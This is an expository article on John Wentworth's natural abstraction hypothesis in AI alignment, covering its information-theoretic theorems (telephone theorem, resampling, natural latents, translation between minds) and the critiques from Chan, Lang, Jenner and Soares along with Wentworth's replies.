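# John Wentworth's natural abstraction agenda: its theory, its critics and its tests on real systems

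## The hypothesis and the case for starting from physics

Natural abstraction is a research topic in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It concerns where concepts come from. A tree contains an enormous number of atoms, but people can describe it briefly by its species, height and location. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the physical world favours some short descriptions over others, so very different minds, including artificial ones, will tend to arrive at roughly the same set.

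John Wentworth developed the hypothesis. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), he described himself as a 29-year-old self-employed researcher who lived on grants and published mostly on the web forum LessWrong. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists one of those grants, $35,000 for tools to test the hypothesis. The effort has stayed small, with between one and ten full-time workers according to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a catalogue of alignment research.

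### The claim and its parts

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) breaks the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters "far away" fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system has. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds to one number, the gear's angle of rotation. A resistor in a circuit behaves according to V = IR, whatever its molecules are doing. The second claim, convergence, is that a wide variety of learning systems will settle on approximately the same summaries. The third, human-compatibility, is that people already use these summaries in everyday thought and language.

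Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions. For convergence, he wants theorems that specify which systems will learn which abstractions in which environments, though in 2021 he admitted that he did not yet know what those theorems should be. The convergence claim is demanding because it concerns internal structure, and two systems could make identical predictions while representing the world differently.

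Two years later Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, reviewed the whole programme, checked their understanding with Wentworth in person, and divided it differently. Their universality hypothesis is that most cognitive systems learn and use similar abstractions. Their redundant information hypothesis is that a particular piece of Wentworth's mathematics correctly describes those abstractions. The first could be true even if the second is false, because minds might converge for reasons that the mathematics doesn't capture.

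The reviewers define universality more exactly than as "similar concepts". In their version, a fairly small pool of information contains everything that most minds track, and the abstractions within the pool are roughly discrete. For example, a gear has a rotation speed and a temperature. A mind could logically track some weighted sum of the two, and varying the weights would generate endlessly many slightly different concepts. The hypothesis is that minds never or hardly ever do this, and that general-purpose minds can pick up any natural abstraction once they need it, as someone who has never seen snow learns the concept from a few examples. The breadth of the class of minds remains vague. Wentworth's working answer at the time was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which covers both evolved brains and trained neural networks.

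Redundant information is information that an observer can recover from many separate parts of a system. For example, an observer can work out the gear's rotation speed from any small patch of it, using the average velocity of the patch's atoms and their distance from the axis. The velocity of a single atom can't be recovered from other parts of the gear in this way. The redundant information hypothesis holds that all natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, and that most information in the universe is not redundant, because interactions are local and noise degrades the information they pass along. Wentworth told the reviewers that he was less sure of the specific formal definitions of redundancy than of most of the other claims.

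### The gas in the box

Wentworth's most frequent example is a gas, in its simplest form a set of tiny billiard balls bouncing around a box without losing energy. Suppose an observer measures every ball's position and velocity at the start. No instrument is perfectly precise, so each measurement has a small error. When two balls collide, a slight difference in where they touch becomes a larger difference in the angles at which they separate. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan, Wentworth says the error roughly doubles with each collision. At that rate, an error of one nanometre exceeds the width of a real billiard ball after 26 collisions. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only about ten collisions.

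Information theory makes this precise. The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about it, measured in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a two-headed coin has none. As the collisions continue, the entropy of the observer's forecast for the visible arrangement of the gas rises towards its maximum.

Uncertainty about some quantities does not grow. Collisions move energy between balls but leave the total unchanged, and the number of balls and the volume of the box also stay fixed. An observer who is slightly unsure of the total energy at the start stays only slightly unsure of it. The best available forecast is therefore the most uncertain distribution consistent with those three numbers. This is the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the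 temperature and k is a constant.

This is puzzling because the balls' laws of motion are deterministic and destroy no information. Wentworth's *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* explains where the rest of the information goes. If each position is written as a binary number, then with every step the leading digits of the later state depend on digits further back in the initial state, beyond the reach of any measurement. The observer's initial knowledge is now about the leading digits and the unmeasurable ones in combination, and gives almost no information about either alone. Similarly, if someone tosses two coins in secret and reports only that they match, the listener gains one bit about the pair and nothing about either coin.

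Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), measures this as the number of bits of uncertainty about X that knowing Y removes. The mutual information between the two coins is zero before the report and one bit after it, when each coin completely reveals the other. For the gas, the mutual information between the measurements at the start and the visible state much later falls to whatever the conserved quantities carry. Once the energy, particle number and volume are known, the early measurements add practically nothing to an observer's knowledge of the later state. The early measurements X and the later state Y are conditionally independent given the summary Z, so P(X,Y|Z) = P(X|Z)P(Y|Z). Wentworth calls a low-dimensional Z with this property an abstraction.

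Markov chains and Markov blankets extend the picture from time to space. A Markov chain is a sequence of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, like a message whispered down a line of people. Information about the first variable never increases along the chain. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates a part of a system from the rest, so that all influence between the two passes through it. Influences in physics travel locally and no faster than light, so a closed surface around a water bottle, followed through time, can serve as a blanket. A series of such surfaces, each enclosing the one before, forms a Markov chain leading outwards. "Far away" can then be defined exactly, without measuring distance, as many blankets out. Wentworth's first main result, the telephone theorem, describes what information survives across many blankets.

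Any observer with finite measurements, whether human, alien or superintelligence, ends up with the same three numbers, regardless of how its mind is designed. *The Plan* (2023), one of Wentworth's regular statements of strategy, quotes the alignment researcher Nate Soares on the sharp divide in the gas between omniscient observers and all others, which puts a superintelligence on the same side as a human scientist. *The Plan* (2025) calls this approach "territory-first", because it looks for the properties of a physical system that single out one summary. The "mind-first" alternative is to train neural networks on real-world data, look for regularities in how they store it, and infer the structure of the world from those regularities. Wentworth considers that approach much less well understood.

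He also has a reason to think that the loss of detail is common. For almost every function that turns a million input bits into one output bit, an observer who knows the function and all but 50 of the inputs can predict the output hardly better than by tossing a coin. On this view, the few quantities in nature that an observer can predict despite missing a few inputs stand out to anyone who needs to predict something.

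Still, the gas is an easy case. Wentworth told Filan that in physics "we're kind of on easy mode because chaos is a thing". Physicists knew the conserved quantities long before anyone asked which concepts an alien would use, and no conservation law applies to the category "tree". For everyday concepts, he relies on an argument about how children learn words. For a picture of a million bits, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting apples from everything else, and a learner with no prior expectations would need roughly 2^1,000,000 labelled examples to find the right one. Babies need only one or two, so they must start with strong expectations about what kind of thing a concept is.

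That much seems hard to deny, but the expectations might reflect how human brains are built as easily as how the world is structured. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore count agreement among people as weak evidence about minds in general. Their evidence from machines is mixed. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, formed concepts that human players use. But Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, could learn different representations of an algebraic task.

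### Why alignment might depend on it

People care about trees, cars and other people, but a complete physical description of the world would list the states of quantum fields instead. Anyone who wants to specify human values precisely therefore has to define "tree" or "person" in terms a machine can use, and that machine may have concepts of its own. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, this translation is feasible because people and the machine have learned roughly the same concepts.

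Wentworth's plan builds on this. In the original version, *The Plan* (2021), he meant to clear up the confusions about what an agent is and then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. By 2023 the second step had changed. Researchers would first understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. They would then look for a good target among those concepts and "retarget the search", which means taking the part of the system that works out how to reach goals and pointing it at the chosen concept. *Convergence of abstractions*, by another group, describes a similar hope of building a relatively simple optimiser around an AI's existing representation of human values, but presents this as one stage in a longer programme and far from a sufficient plan.

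Among other things, the scheme requires that the AI contain a search process that someone can redirect and that its concepts include a suitable target. A reader of the 2025 update doubted the second requirement, arguing that love and humour may be natural concepts for creatures with human brains but much less so for an AI. The way people revise their values on reflection may also depend on those brains. The gas argument does not answer this objection, since it covers only concepts that do not depend on the observer. Chan, Lang and Jenner see some value in the hypothesis even if human values are not natural abstractions, because an AI would still have simple internal versions of many other human concepts, which would help people inspect it. They suggest that if universality is false, more effort should go into making AI systems use human concepts.

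### Theory before engineering

People usually build difficult things by making a crude version, measuring it and improving it. Wentworth thinks this fails when the builders cannot tell whether a change is an improvement. Engineers who kept extending the range of gliders would never reach the moon, and getting from castles to skyscrapers took advances in materials and structural science, not just higher piles of stone. The 2025 edition of *The Plan* argues that, historically, engineering has typically worked well in fields whose theoretical foundations were already solid, because theory cuts down the number of things to try.

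Wentworth's favourite illustration of what a good theory supplies is a device that leaks radio signals. If its designers only ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the secrets inside, a clever eavesdropper can still extract the secrets through more complicated statistical patterns. If they instead bring the mutual information between signal and secrets to zero, an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the secrets from the signal. Zero correlation is therefore only a proxy for "no leak", which is defined exactly by zero mutual information. Wentworth wants equally exact definitions of "agent", "goal" and "concept", because a powerful optimiser will find any gap between a proxy and what it stands for.

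The obvious counterexample is deep learning, which advanced for years through trial and error with little theory. In Wentworth's reading, early researchers wrote their own categories into their programs and failed, while later ones let optimisation discover better categories, but in a form that people cannot read. On this reading, trial and error produced capability but no progress on alignment. He still sees value in engineering. Failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors, and his own theorising has an engineering goal, an "abstraction thermometer" that would output any system's abstractions in a standard format. No such instrument exists, and the shortage of experiments has become one of the main complaints against the programme.

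Wentworth starts with abstraction because he sees it as a robust bottleneck, a problem that blocks many different plans and so probably also blocks plans nobody has thought of yet. His first example is interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Researchers often pick a convenient unit, such as the single neuron, and then find that it responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth takes this as a sign that they should have discovered the unit instead of choosing it. The theory of agents has a similar problem. To define a bacterium as something that makes copies of itself, one has to say when one lump of matter counts as a copy of another, even though no two match atom for atom. Wentworth guesses that this is most of the difficulty.

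Chan, Lang and Jenner find the argument plausible but warn that it may prove too much. The same reasoning implies that nobody should have studied probability before measure theory, the branch of mathematics that defines probability's basic objects, yet people did a great deal of useful work on probability without it. Wentworth's case is stronger for interpretability, where the choice of unit affects every result, than for fields where rough definitions are already useful.

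### What physics offers

Wentworth told Filan that he started from two puzzles outside physics. Biologists speak of the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and making decisions, but their equations contain nothing that corresponds to a goal. Financial markets are very hard to exploit, so according to standard theorems they should act like a single rational agent, but they do not. In his *Study Guide* for aspiring researchers, he describes a broad technical education, partly at Harvey Mudd College, and calls skipping statistical mechanics "probably my biggest mistake" in undergraduate coursework. He values the subject as another way to see probability and information theory, with everyday applications, and says that chaos is central to his work on abstraction. The slides for his talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, at the Topos Institute, open with billiards and electronics,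 which he labels "stat-mech-flavored" examples.

Wentworth's approach would be familiar to a physicist. Statistical mechanics already explains how a few numbers can summarise some 10²³ particles, and he proposes to apply the same tools to concepts. He also offers the prospect of laws that do not depend on the observer, which physicists value.

In a comment on the 2023 review, a physicist connected Wentworth's theory to his own work in quantum mechanics. He studies how to define the separate "branches" into which the wavefunction, the complete quantum description of a system, appears to divide. His approach builds on quantum Darwinism, a theory that his doctoral adviser Wojciech Zurek developed with collaborators. In this theory, the environment of a quantum object, such as the light scattering off it, carries away many copies of certain facts about the object. Those facts seem objective because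 different observers can intercept different portions of the light and agree on what they find. This is very nearly Wentworth's notion of redundant information. The two theories also share a difficulty, since both need a preferred way to divide the world into parts before anyone can count copies. The physicist and his colleagues use spatial locality to choose theirs.

The physicist's second parallel, with hydrodynamic variables, shows a difference from Wentworth's theory. These variables are quantities such as the density, temperature and momentum of each small region of a fluid. Wentworth had noted that they matter because they are locally conserved. The physicist thought Wentworth had passed over what many regard as their most useful property: they have closed equations of motion, so their future values can be predicted from their present ones without following the molecules. Most variables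 lack this property. Another participant in the discussion replied that, as far as he had understood Wentworth in conversation, Wentworth was deliberately not defining abstractions by their predictability. Wentworth's mathematics identifies which information travels, but it does not supply the laws that connect the resulting quantities. The 2025 edition of *The Plan* lists those laws, such as the gas laws, among the problems still to solve.

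## The main theorems and what they say

Collisions in the gas erase most information about its starting state but leave a few quantities unchanged. *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth's first general result, extends this pattern to any system in which influence must pass through many layers. His later results describe the surviving information in ways that depend less on the route it takes. By 2025 he was using them to work out when one mind can translate its concepts into another's.

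### Information over long distances

The Telephone Theorem is named after the children's whispering game. By the end of the line the words are usually nonsense, but the last player might still guess the message's length, because each player passes that on fairly reliably. In the theorem, nested Markov blankets take the place of the players. For example, a toaster affects a thermometer across the kitchen only through successive layers of air. Information can survive even if the message changes from layer to layer. If the air is predictably cooler further out, an observer can correct for that. Only unpredictable disturbances, such as small draughts, destroy information.

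Let M₀ be the starting state and M₁, M₂, … the states of successive blankets. As in any Markov chain, the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ never rises as n grows. Since it also can't fall below zero, it must approach a limit. After enough layers, the remaining information about M₀ therefore passes through later layers almost intact.

Leon Lang's note *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* works out what "losing nothing" means for variables with finitely many values. Two successive layers carry equal information about the start exactly when there are functions f and g such that f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1 and these values contain everything the two layers reveal about M₀. Wentworth calls such an equation a deterministic constraint. In the gas, the energy computed from one snapshot equals the energy computed from the next. The proof takes f(m) to be the probability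 distribution over starting states that an observer would have after seeing Mₙ = m, and defines g likewise from Mₙ₊₁. If no information disappears between the two layers, observers at either layer arrive at the same distribution.

A system of two fair bits shows how sharp the divide becomes between perfect copying and copying with 90% accuracy, which preserves almost nothing over a long distance. Suppose each layer copies the first bit perfectly and flips the second with probability 0.1. After one step, the second bit carries 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits of information about its original value, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. After ten steps, the probability that it differs from its original value is (1 − 0.8¹⁰)/2 ≈ 0.446, and it carries only about 0.008 bits, while the first bit still carries exactly one. The total falls from 2 bits to about 1.53 after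 one step and 1.008 after ten, and it approaches 1 as more layers are added.

Wentworth himself points out a loophole. Suppose someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an old one, then throws the old one away. Each cut has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The person then does the same with each new piece, and so on. No quantity is ever exactly equal from one generation to the next, but information about the original length survives because the number of strings doubles each time and their errors partly cancel. The average length typically shifts by σ/√2 in the first generation, σ/2 in the second and σ/√8 in the third. Even after infinitely many generations, the total error has a standard deviation of only σ. The average becomes a deterministic constraint only in the limit, not at any particular step. Wentworth suspected that all such cases involve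 roughly this kind of averaging, but he had no proof.

The theorem doesn't limit how much information survives. If every layer copied everything, all of it would survive and the theorem would still hold. The surviving summary also depends on the starting point and the sequence of blankets, so two observers who choose different blankets could get different summaries.

### Redundancy by resampling

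In February 2022, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth removed the dependence on blankets and turned the idea of redundant information into a procedure. It starts with variables X₁, …, Xₙ whose joint distribution is known. It discards the value of one variable and draws a new value from P(Xᵢ | all the other variables), then does the same with another variable, and repeats this many times. The redundant information is whatever the final values still reveal about the initial ones.

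For the rotating gear, each variable might describe the positions and velocities of about a hundred atoms in one tiny patch of metal. Throwing away a patch permanently destroys the information about how its individual atoms were jittering. But the other patches still determine the gear's rotation speed, so the replacement atoms have new jitter and the same average rotation. After many rounds of replacement, only the rotation speed remains from the original gear.

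A coin and a written record of how it landed make an even simpler system. If the record is always right, repeatedly redrawing each from the other preserves the original result forever. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each round of two redraws has roughly a 20% chance of losing the original result, and after a hundred rounds practically nothing of it is left. This is the same all-or-nothing pattern as in the telephone theorem.

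Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to draw typical examples from distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. They want the results not to depend on the starting values, but Wentworth is interested in the information about those values that persists. In a finite system where every combination of values has some chance of occurring, all of this information eventually disappears, although in a large system this can take exponentially long. To get exact conservation when every combination is possible, Wentworth imagines infinitely many variables, and then the order of the limits matters.

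Suppose a model contains the length of a stick and n measurements of it, each with error σ. One round of redrawing shifts the length by about σ/√n, and T rounds shift it by about σ√(T/n). With a million measurements and a hundred rounds, the drift is around a hundredth of σ. With a hundred measurements and a million rounds, it is around a hundred times σ, and the original length is lost. Wentworth admitted he dealt with such subtleties mainly by ignoring them. He aimed for "physics-level rigor" and expected that a mathematician could repair any errors.

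With that caveat, he argued that if each part of a system interacts directly only with its neighbours, this locality still holds for an observer who has learned the conserved quantities. For example, someone who knows how fast the gear is turning can study the vibrations in one region by looking only at the adjacent metal.

Wentworth's main result is that parts of the system that are far apart are independent given the quantities that resampling conserves. By the telephone theorem, any information that travels through many layers must be computable from each layer separately. When resampling redraws a variable in one layer, the other layers still hold that information, so it survives. So only information that resampling conserves can reach distant parts of the system. The same summary works for every sequence of nested blankets that don't overlap.

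Wentworth considered this enough to call abstractability "basically proven", though he listed the dimension of the summary among the remaining loose ends. This gap is large, because abstractability requires a small summary, and the argument starts from given conserved quantities without showing that there are few of them.

### The smallest sufficient explanation

In December 2022, Wentworth approached the problem from the learner's side. A learner that has seen many trees can model them with a latent variable, a quantity it doesn't observe directly but that explains what it does observe. Here, that variable consists of the general facts about trees. Once the learner knows those facts, one tree gives no further information about another. Many latent variables meet this condition, including useless ones such as a complete list of facts about every tree. Wentworth wanted the smallest, meaning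 the one whose information all the others contain.

The smallest latent variable has to be redundant. With just two trees, X₁ and X₂, a complete description of X₁ is a valid latent variable, because someone who knows everything about X₁ can't learn more about it from X₂. A complete description of X₂ is valid for the same reason. Since every valid latent variable contains the smallest one, the smallest must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. With more trees, a description of all but one of them is valid, so the smallest latent variable must be recoverable whichever tree is missing. This is the same property that lets information survive when Gibbs sampling redraws one variable at a time. The redundant information is the smallest latent variable if it makes the trees independent, and otherwise no smallest one exists.

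This largely repackaged *A Correspondence Theorem*, in which Wentworth looked for conditions under which parts of a scientific model must have counterparts in any future theory that predicts well enough. He had at one point dismissed that theorem as a dead end. He had now reached roughly the same object in three ways, through distance, redundancy and minimality, and he counted their agreement among his main mathematical evidence. All three rely on conditional independence, so the agreement is less surprising than it may look. The agreement is also incomplete, because if two trees share a fact that applies to no other tree, the smallest latent variable has to include that fact even though it is not widespread.

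### Natural latents

Real systems are finite and noisy, but these results were either exact or relied on infinite limits. In late 2023, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell published a version that tolerates small errors in a post titled *Natural Latents*. Their 2025 paper, also titled *Natural Latents*, simplifies the definition. A natural latent Λ over the parts X₁, …, Xₙ satisfies two conditions. Mediation requires the parts to be independent given Λ, so that P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) × … × P(Xₙ|Λ). Redundancy requires each part alone to determine Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = … = fₙ(Xₙ). The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent over well-separated chunks of the gas.

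Each condition's error is measured in bits. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains once one part is known, H(Λ|Xᵢ). With two parts, the mediation error is the information they still share once Λ is known, I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

The two-bit system shows how distance produces natural latents. Let X₁ be the pair of bits at the start, X₂ the pair some steps later, and Λ the perfectly copied bit. Either pair determines Λ, so the redundancy error is zero. After one step, the noisy bits share 0.53 bits of information that Λ doesn't explain, so mediation fails badly. After ten steps they share only 0.008 bits, and Λ is a natural latent to a good approximation.

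The 2023 post used a weaker redundancy condition, in which Λ has to be recoverable when any one part is left out. For example, 999 rolls of a loaded die give practically the same estimate of its bias as 1,000 rolls do, while a single roll is almost useless for estimating it. But the error bounds grow with the number of parts. Wentworth and Lorell usually deal with this by grouping the rolls into two batches of 500, either of which gives a decent estimate. A batch only narrows the bias to a range, though, and whether a precisely determined latent always exists alongside one determined only to within a range became a separate research problem.

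More precision can also ruin a natural latent. The exact tally of 1,000 rolls fails mediation, even though it resembles a sharper version of the die's bias. Anyone who knows the tally and 999 of the rolls can deduce the last one, so the rolls are not independent given the tally.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. The 2023 post compares the mediator Λ to a pipe. If all information shared by X₁ and X₂ has to flow through Λ, then anything an observer can learn from either end must also be visible in the pipe. To prove the theorem, let Λ be a mediator and R a redundant variable, so that an observer can compute R from X₁ or from X₂ and always get the same answer. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers are independent too. Since the answers are also always equal, neither can vary, because otherwise learning one would reveal the other. R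 therefore has only one possible value given Λ. When the conditions hold only approximately, the remaining uncertainty satisfies H(R|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_med and ε_red are the mediation and redundancy errors.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they contain the same information, perhaps under different labels.

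Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which amounts to noting whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias exactly mediates between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same median unless the coin is close to fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median.

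A rough estimate agrees. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so only the 6% of possible biases closest to one half leave much doubt about the median, and those leave about one bit. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. A more careful derivation halves that bound, because Carol can read the first median off the first batch without error. The median isn't itself a natural latent, because two batches that both come up mostly heads still share information about how strongly the coin favours heads.

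### Translation between two minds

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the worry that two theories can make identical predictions yet have completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents in this position, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever latent variable he uses.

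Their theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else.
- They split those observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. The parts will typically be separate in space or time, but the mathematics doesn't require this.
- Each agent's latent variable fully mediates between X₁ and X₂ within that agent's own model.

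Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent variable is natural. The "if" half holds because her latent variable is redundant and Bob's is a mediator, so his determines hers. For the "only if" half, suppose Bob uses all of X₁ as his latent variable, which he can do because X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂. He could equally use X₂. Alice's guarantee must hold for every latent variable Bob could choose, including these two, so hers must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem needs the assumption that her own latent variable mediates, because without it she could get the guarantee by choosing a constant, which anyone can compute from anything.

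The theorem doesn't require Bob to think like Alice. Suppose Alice describes a gear by its rotation speed while Bob tracks every atom in one patch of it. Bob may have no concept of rotation, but he has enough information to calculate the speed. Alice can't reconstruct Bob's atoms, so translation works in only one direction unless Bob's latent variable is natural too. Wentworth and Lorell also apply the theorem to the history of science, with a present-day scientist as Alice and a future one as Bob. Present-day scientists who work with natural latents can expect their concepts to have counterparts in later theories that meet the same assumptions.

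This result comes closest to fulfilling the hope that people and AI systems can understand each other's concepts. It proves that a translation exists but gives no method for finding it, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. It also doesn't prove that learning systems will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that they will, because a system with limited bandwidth that has to predict some observations from others should favour the smallest mediator, and a system that can't rely on any single input should favour information that is available from many. The argument is plausible, but the 2021 convergence claim remains unproven.

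The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but small disagreements between the agents' predictions can break it. Wentworth and Lorell had raised this problem in 2024, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. A person and an AI system will rarely assign exactly the same probabilities.

### When no useful natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two parts are independent given that shared value. Many systems don't meet these conditions even approximately. The 2023 post gives the example of two flips of a coin with unknown bias. The flips are independent given the bias, but a single flip provides very little information about it, so the redundancy condition fails.

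If all biases are equally likely, two flips of the same coin match two-thirds of the time and share about 0.08 bits of information. Every combination of heads and tails is possible, so any quantity that can be computed with certainty from either flip alone must be a constant, which explains none of that shared information. Grouping enough flips together solves the problem. Each half of a set of 2,000 flips reveals the bias quite precisely, though no single flip does. Whether a system has a useful natural latent can therefore depend on how finely an observer divides it.

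## Objections to the theory and Wentworth's replies

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote full proofs of some of Wentworth's theorems for their 2023 review and concluded that the theorems prove less than his writing implied. Wentworth replied in the comments and accepted much of the criticism. Nate Soares, who had spent part of the previous year trying to understand the same mathematics, published a harsher review soon after.

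### How small the summaries are

The reviewers disputed Wentworth's statement that abstractability was "basically proven", because none of his theorems limits the size of the summary. He replied by admitting he had been "a bit overexcited". He had assumed, based on physics, that only a few quantities would be conserved across many layers, but now thought this was arguably false in general.

The reviewers also noted that the theorems don't show that abstractions are discrete or that minds will learn them. The later uniqueness result for natural latents doesn't settle whether abstractions are discrete either, because two minds can hold the same information but divide it into different variables. One mind could store a gear's rotation speed and temperature separately, while the other stores a weighted sum and a weighted difference of the two. The second mind could calculate the temperature without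 having a concept of it.

Wentworth had also hoped that the uncertainty left once an observer knows a natural abstraction would always follow a distribution from the exponential family, as it does in the gas, where it follows the Boltzmann distribution. In this family, the probability of a state is essentially the exponential of a weighted sum of a few statistics. That would make natural abstractions much easier to compute with.

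His route was a generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem from classical statistics to systems in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. Under this generalisation, if a short summary of the data contains everything the data reveal about a model's parameters, all but a few of the variables must follow an exponential-family form. Wentworth wanted to apply this to resampling, with the conserved quantities as the short summary. He mentioned a proof in his 2022 plan update, but the proof was wrong. By the time of the review, he thought there was an 80% chance that the result itself was false.

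Soares objected that the theorem assumes the short summary exists, which is what a theory of abstraction should explain. Wentworth had thought that a small number of parameters would guarantee one, but a standard example shows that it doesn't. If someone measures a length repeatedly and the errors follow a bell curve of known width, the average of the readings contains all the information they hold about the length. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces far more extreme values, there is still only one unknown length, but no summary shorter than the list of readings keeps all the information about it. Wentworth agreed that this was a "great big gap in the current theorems" and that he had not been paying enough attention to it.

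### The choice of variables

Every version of the theory starts by dividing the system into parts, and the reviewers showed that the choice of division can change the answer. Suppose two particles on a line are either both near +1 or both near −1, with equal probability, and each position also has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. You can tell from either position which side both particles are on, so the positions share almost exactly one bit of information.

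Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. The centre of mass shows which side the particles are on. The separation depends only on the difference between the two jitters, which has the same distribution on either side. For bell-curve jitters of equal size, this difference is also independent of their sum, so the centre of mass and the separation share no information. This change of variables therefore removes the redundant bit without changing the particles.

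Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred way to divide the world into variables because influences are local. He argued that it would make no sense to define variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and that agents don't perceive the world that way. Observers can still describe each patch differently, but relabelling the contents of a single patch doesn't change the information it shares with the others.

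Jenner was not persuaded. He thought it perfectly reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, even though each of these quantities depends on all the particles. He also doubted that allowing only local changes would solve the problem, because a series of overlapping local changes can add up to one that involves many variables. The exchange ended there. Locality rules out some strange divisions, but it doesn't determine how large the patches should be, and the earlier example of 2,000 coin flips shows that whether a useful natural latent exists can depend on their size.

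### The same information in a different form

Information theory measures how much one variable reveals about another, but not how much computation is needed to extract that information. The reviewers illustrated this with a one-way permutation, a one-to-one function f that is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. Because f(X) completely determines X, the mutual information between them is as high as possible, but someone who has only f(X) can't recover X in any reasonable time.

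The translation theorem's guarantee is limited because the function that turns Bob's latent variable into Alice's could be as hard to compute as breaking a cipher. When people say that two minds share a concept, they usually mean that translating between the two versions is fairly easy. The reviewers noted that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's version of universality concerns the circuits that networks learn as well as the information they carry. They also pointed to existing work on a form of information theory that accounts for computational limits. Another reader similarly argued that a theory about what all minds learn should consider how many examples and how much computation the learning takes.

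Wentworth "totally" agreed with the objection and said representation had been his main project for the previous month. The 2025 edition of *The Plan* still lists representation as unsolved.

### From infinite limits to finite systems

The early theorems describe the information that remains across infinitely many layers or variables, but useful concepts depend on information available at intermediate distances. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Chan, Lang and Jenner asked whether the world has clearly separate levels of abstraction or whether one blends into the next, which a theorem about infinite distance can't establish.

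Soares ran into the same problem with the resampling theorem. He tried to work through small examples and learned that the theorem needs infinitely many variables. He then constructed a case where the mutual information in the infinite system differed from the limit of its values in ever-larger finite systems. Wentworth had claimed to meet a physicist's standard of rigor, but Soares replied that physicists tolerate equations that break down at infinity because they work in finite cases. He objected that Wentworth's theorem instead requires the infinite case, and that a result about infinitely many windows establishes nothing about the finite number that exist. He thought the result could probably be repaired.

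Wentworth accepted that finite approximations were the right goal and said he had kept his proofs informal because he didn't yet know the best way to handle the approximations. The finite case had also proved harder than he expected. Later that year he published his answer, natural latents, which apply even to a single gearbox. The theory still doesn't explain why natural latents appear at some scales and not at others.

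The new theory also had an unresolved issue, because redundancy could be defined in two ways. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell use the stricter definition, which requires each part alone to determine Λ. A mediator that meets it, at least approximately, is a deterministic natural latent. A stochastic natural latent has to meet only a weaker condition. An observer who has seen X₁ may still be unsure about Λ, but X₂ would add almost no information about it, so I(Λ;X₂|X₁) is close to zero, and the same holds with the parts reversed.

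A comment under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) describes a mirror that fogs at about the same temperatures that give a person goosebumps. The exact temperature is a stochastic natural latent. Someone who sees the fog learns nothing more about the temperature from the goosebumps, but can't tell what it is to the nearest degree. Whether it is cold enough for fog is a deterministic natural latent, because a person can tell from either the fog or the goosebumps.

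Stochastic latents are relatively easy to look for in data, but deterministic ones give stronger guarantees. An earlier version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper relied on stochastic latents. They later called that version "mediocre" because every result came with an "ugly and confusing caveat". They wanted to prove that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one exists too. In *$500 Bounty Problem* (April 2025), they offered a prize for a proof.

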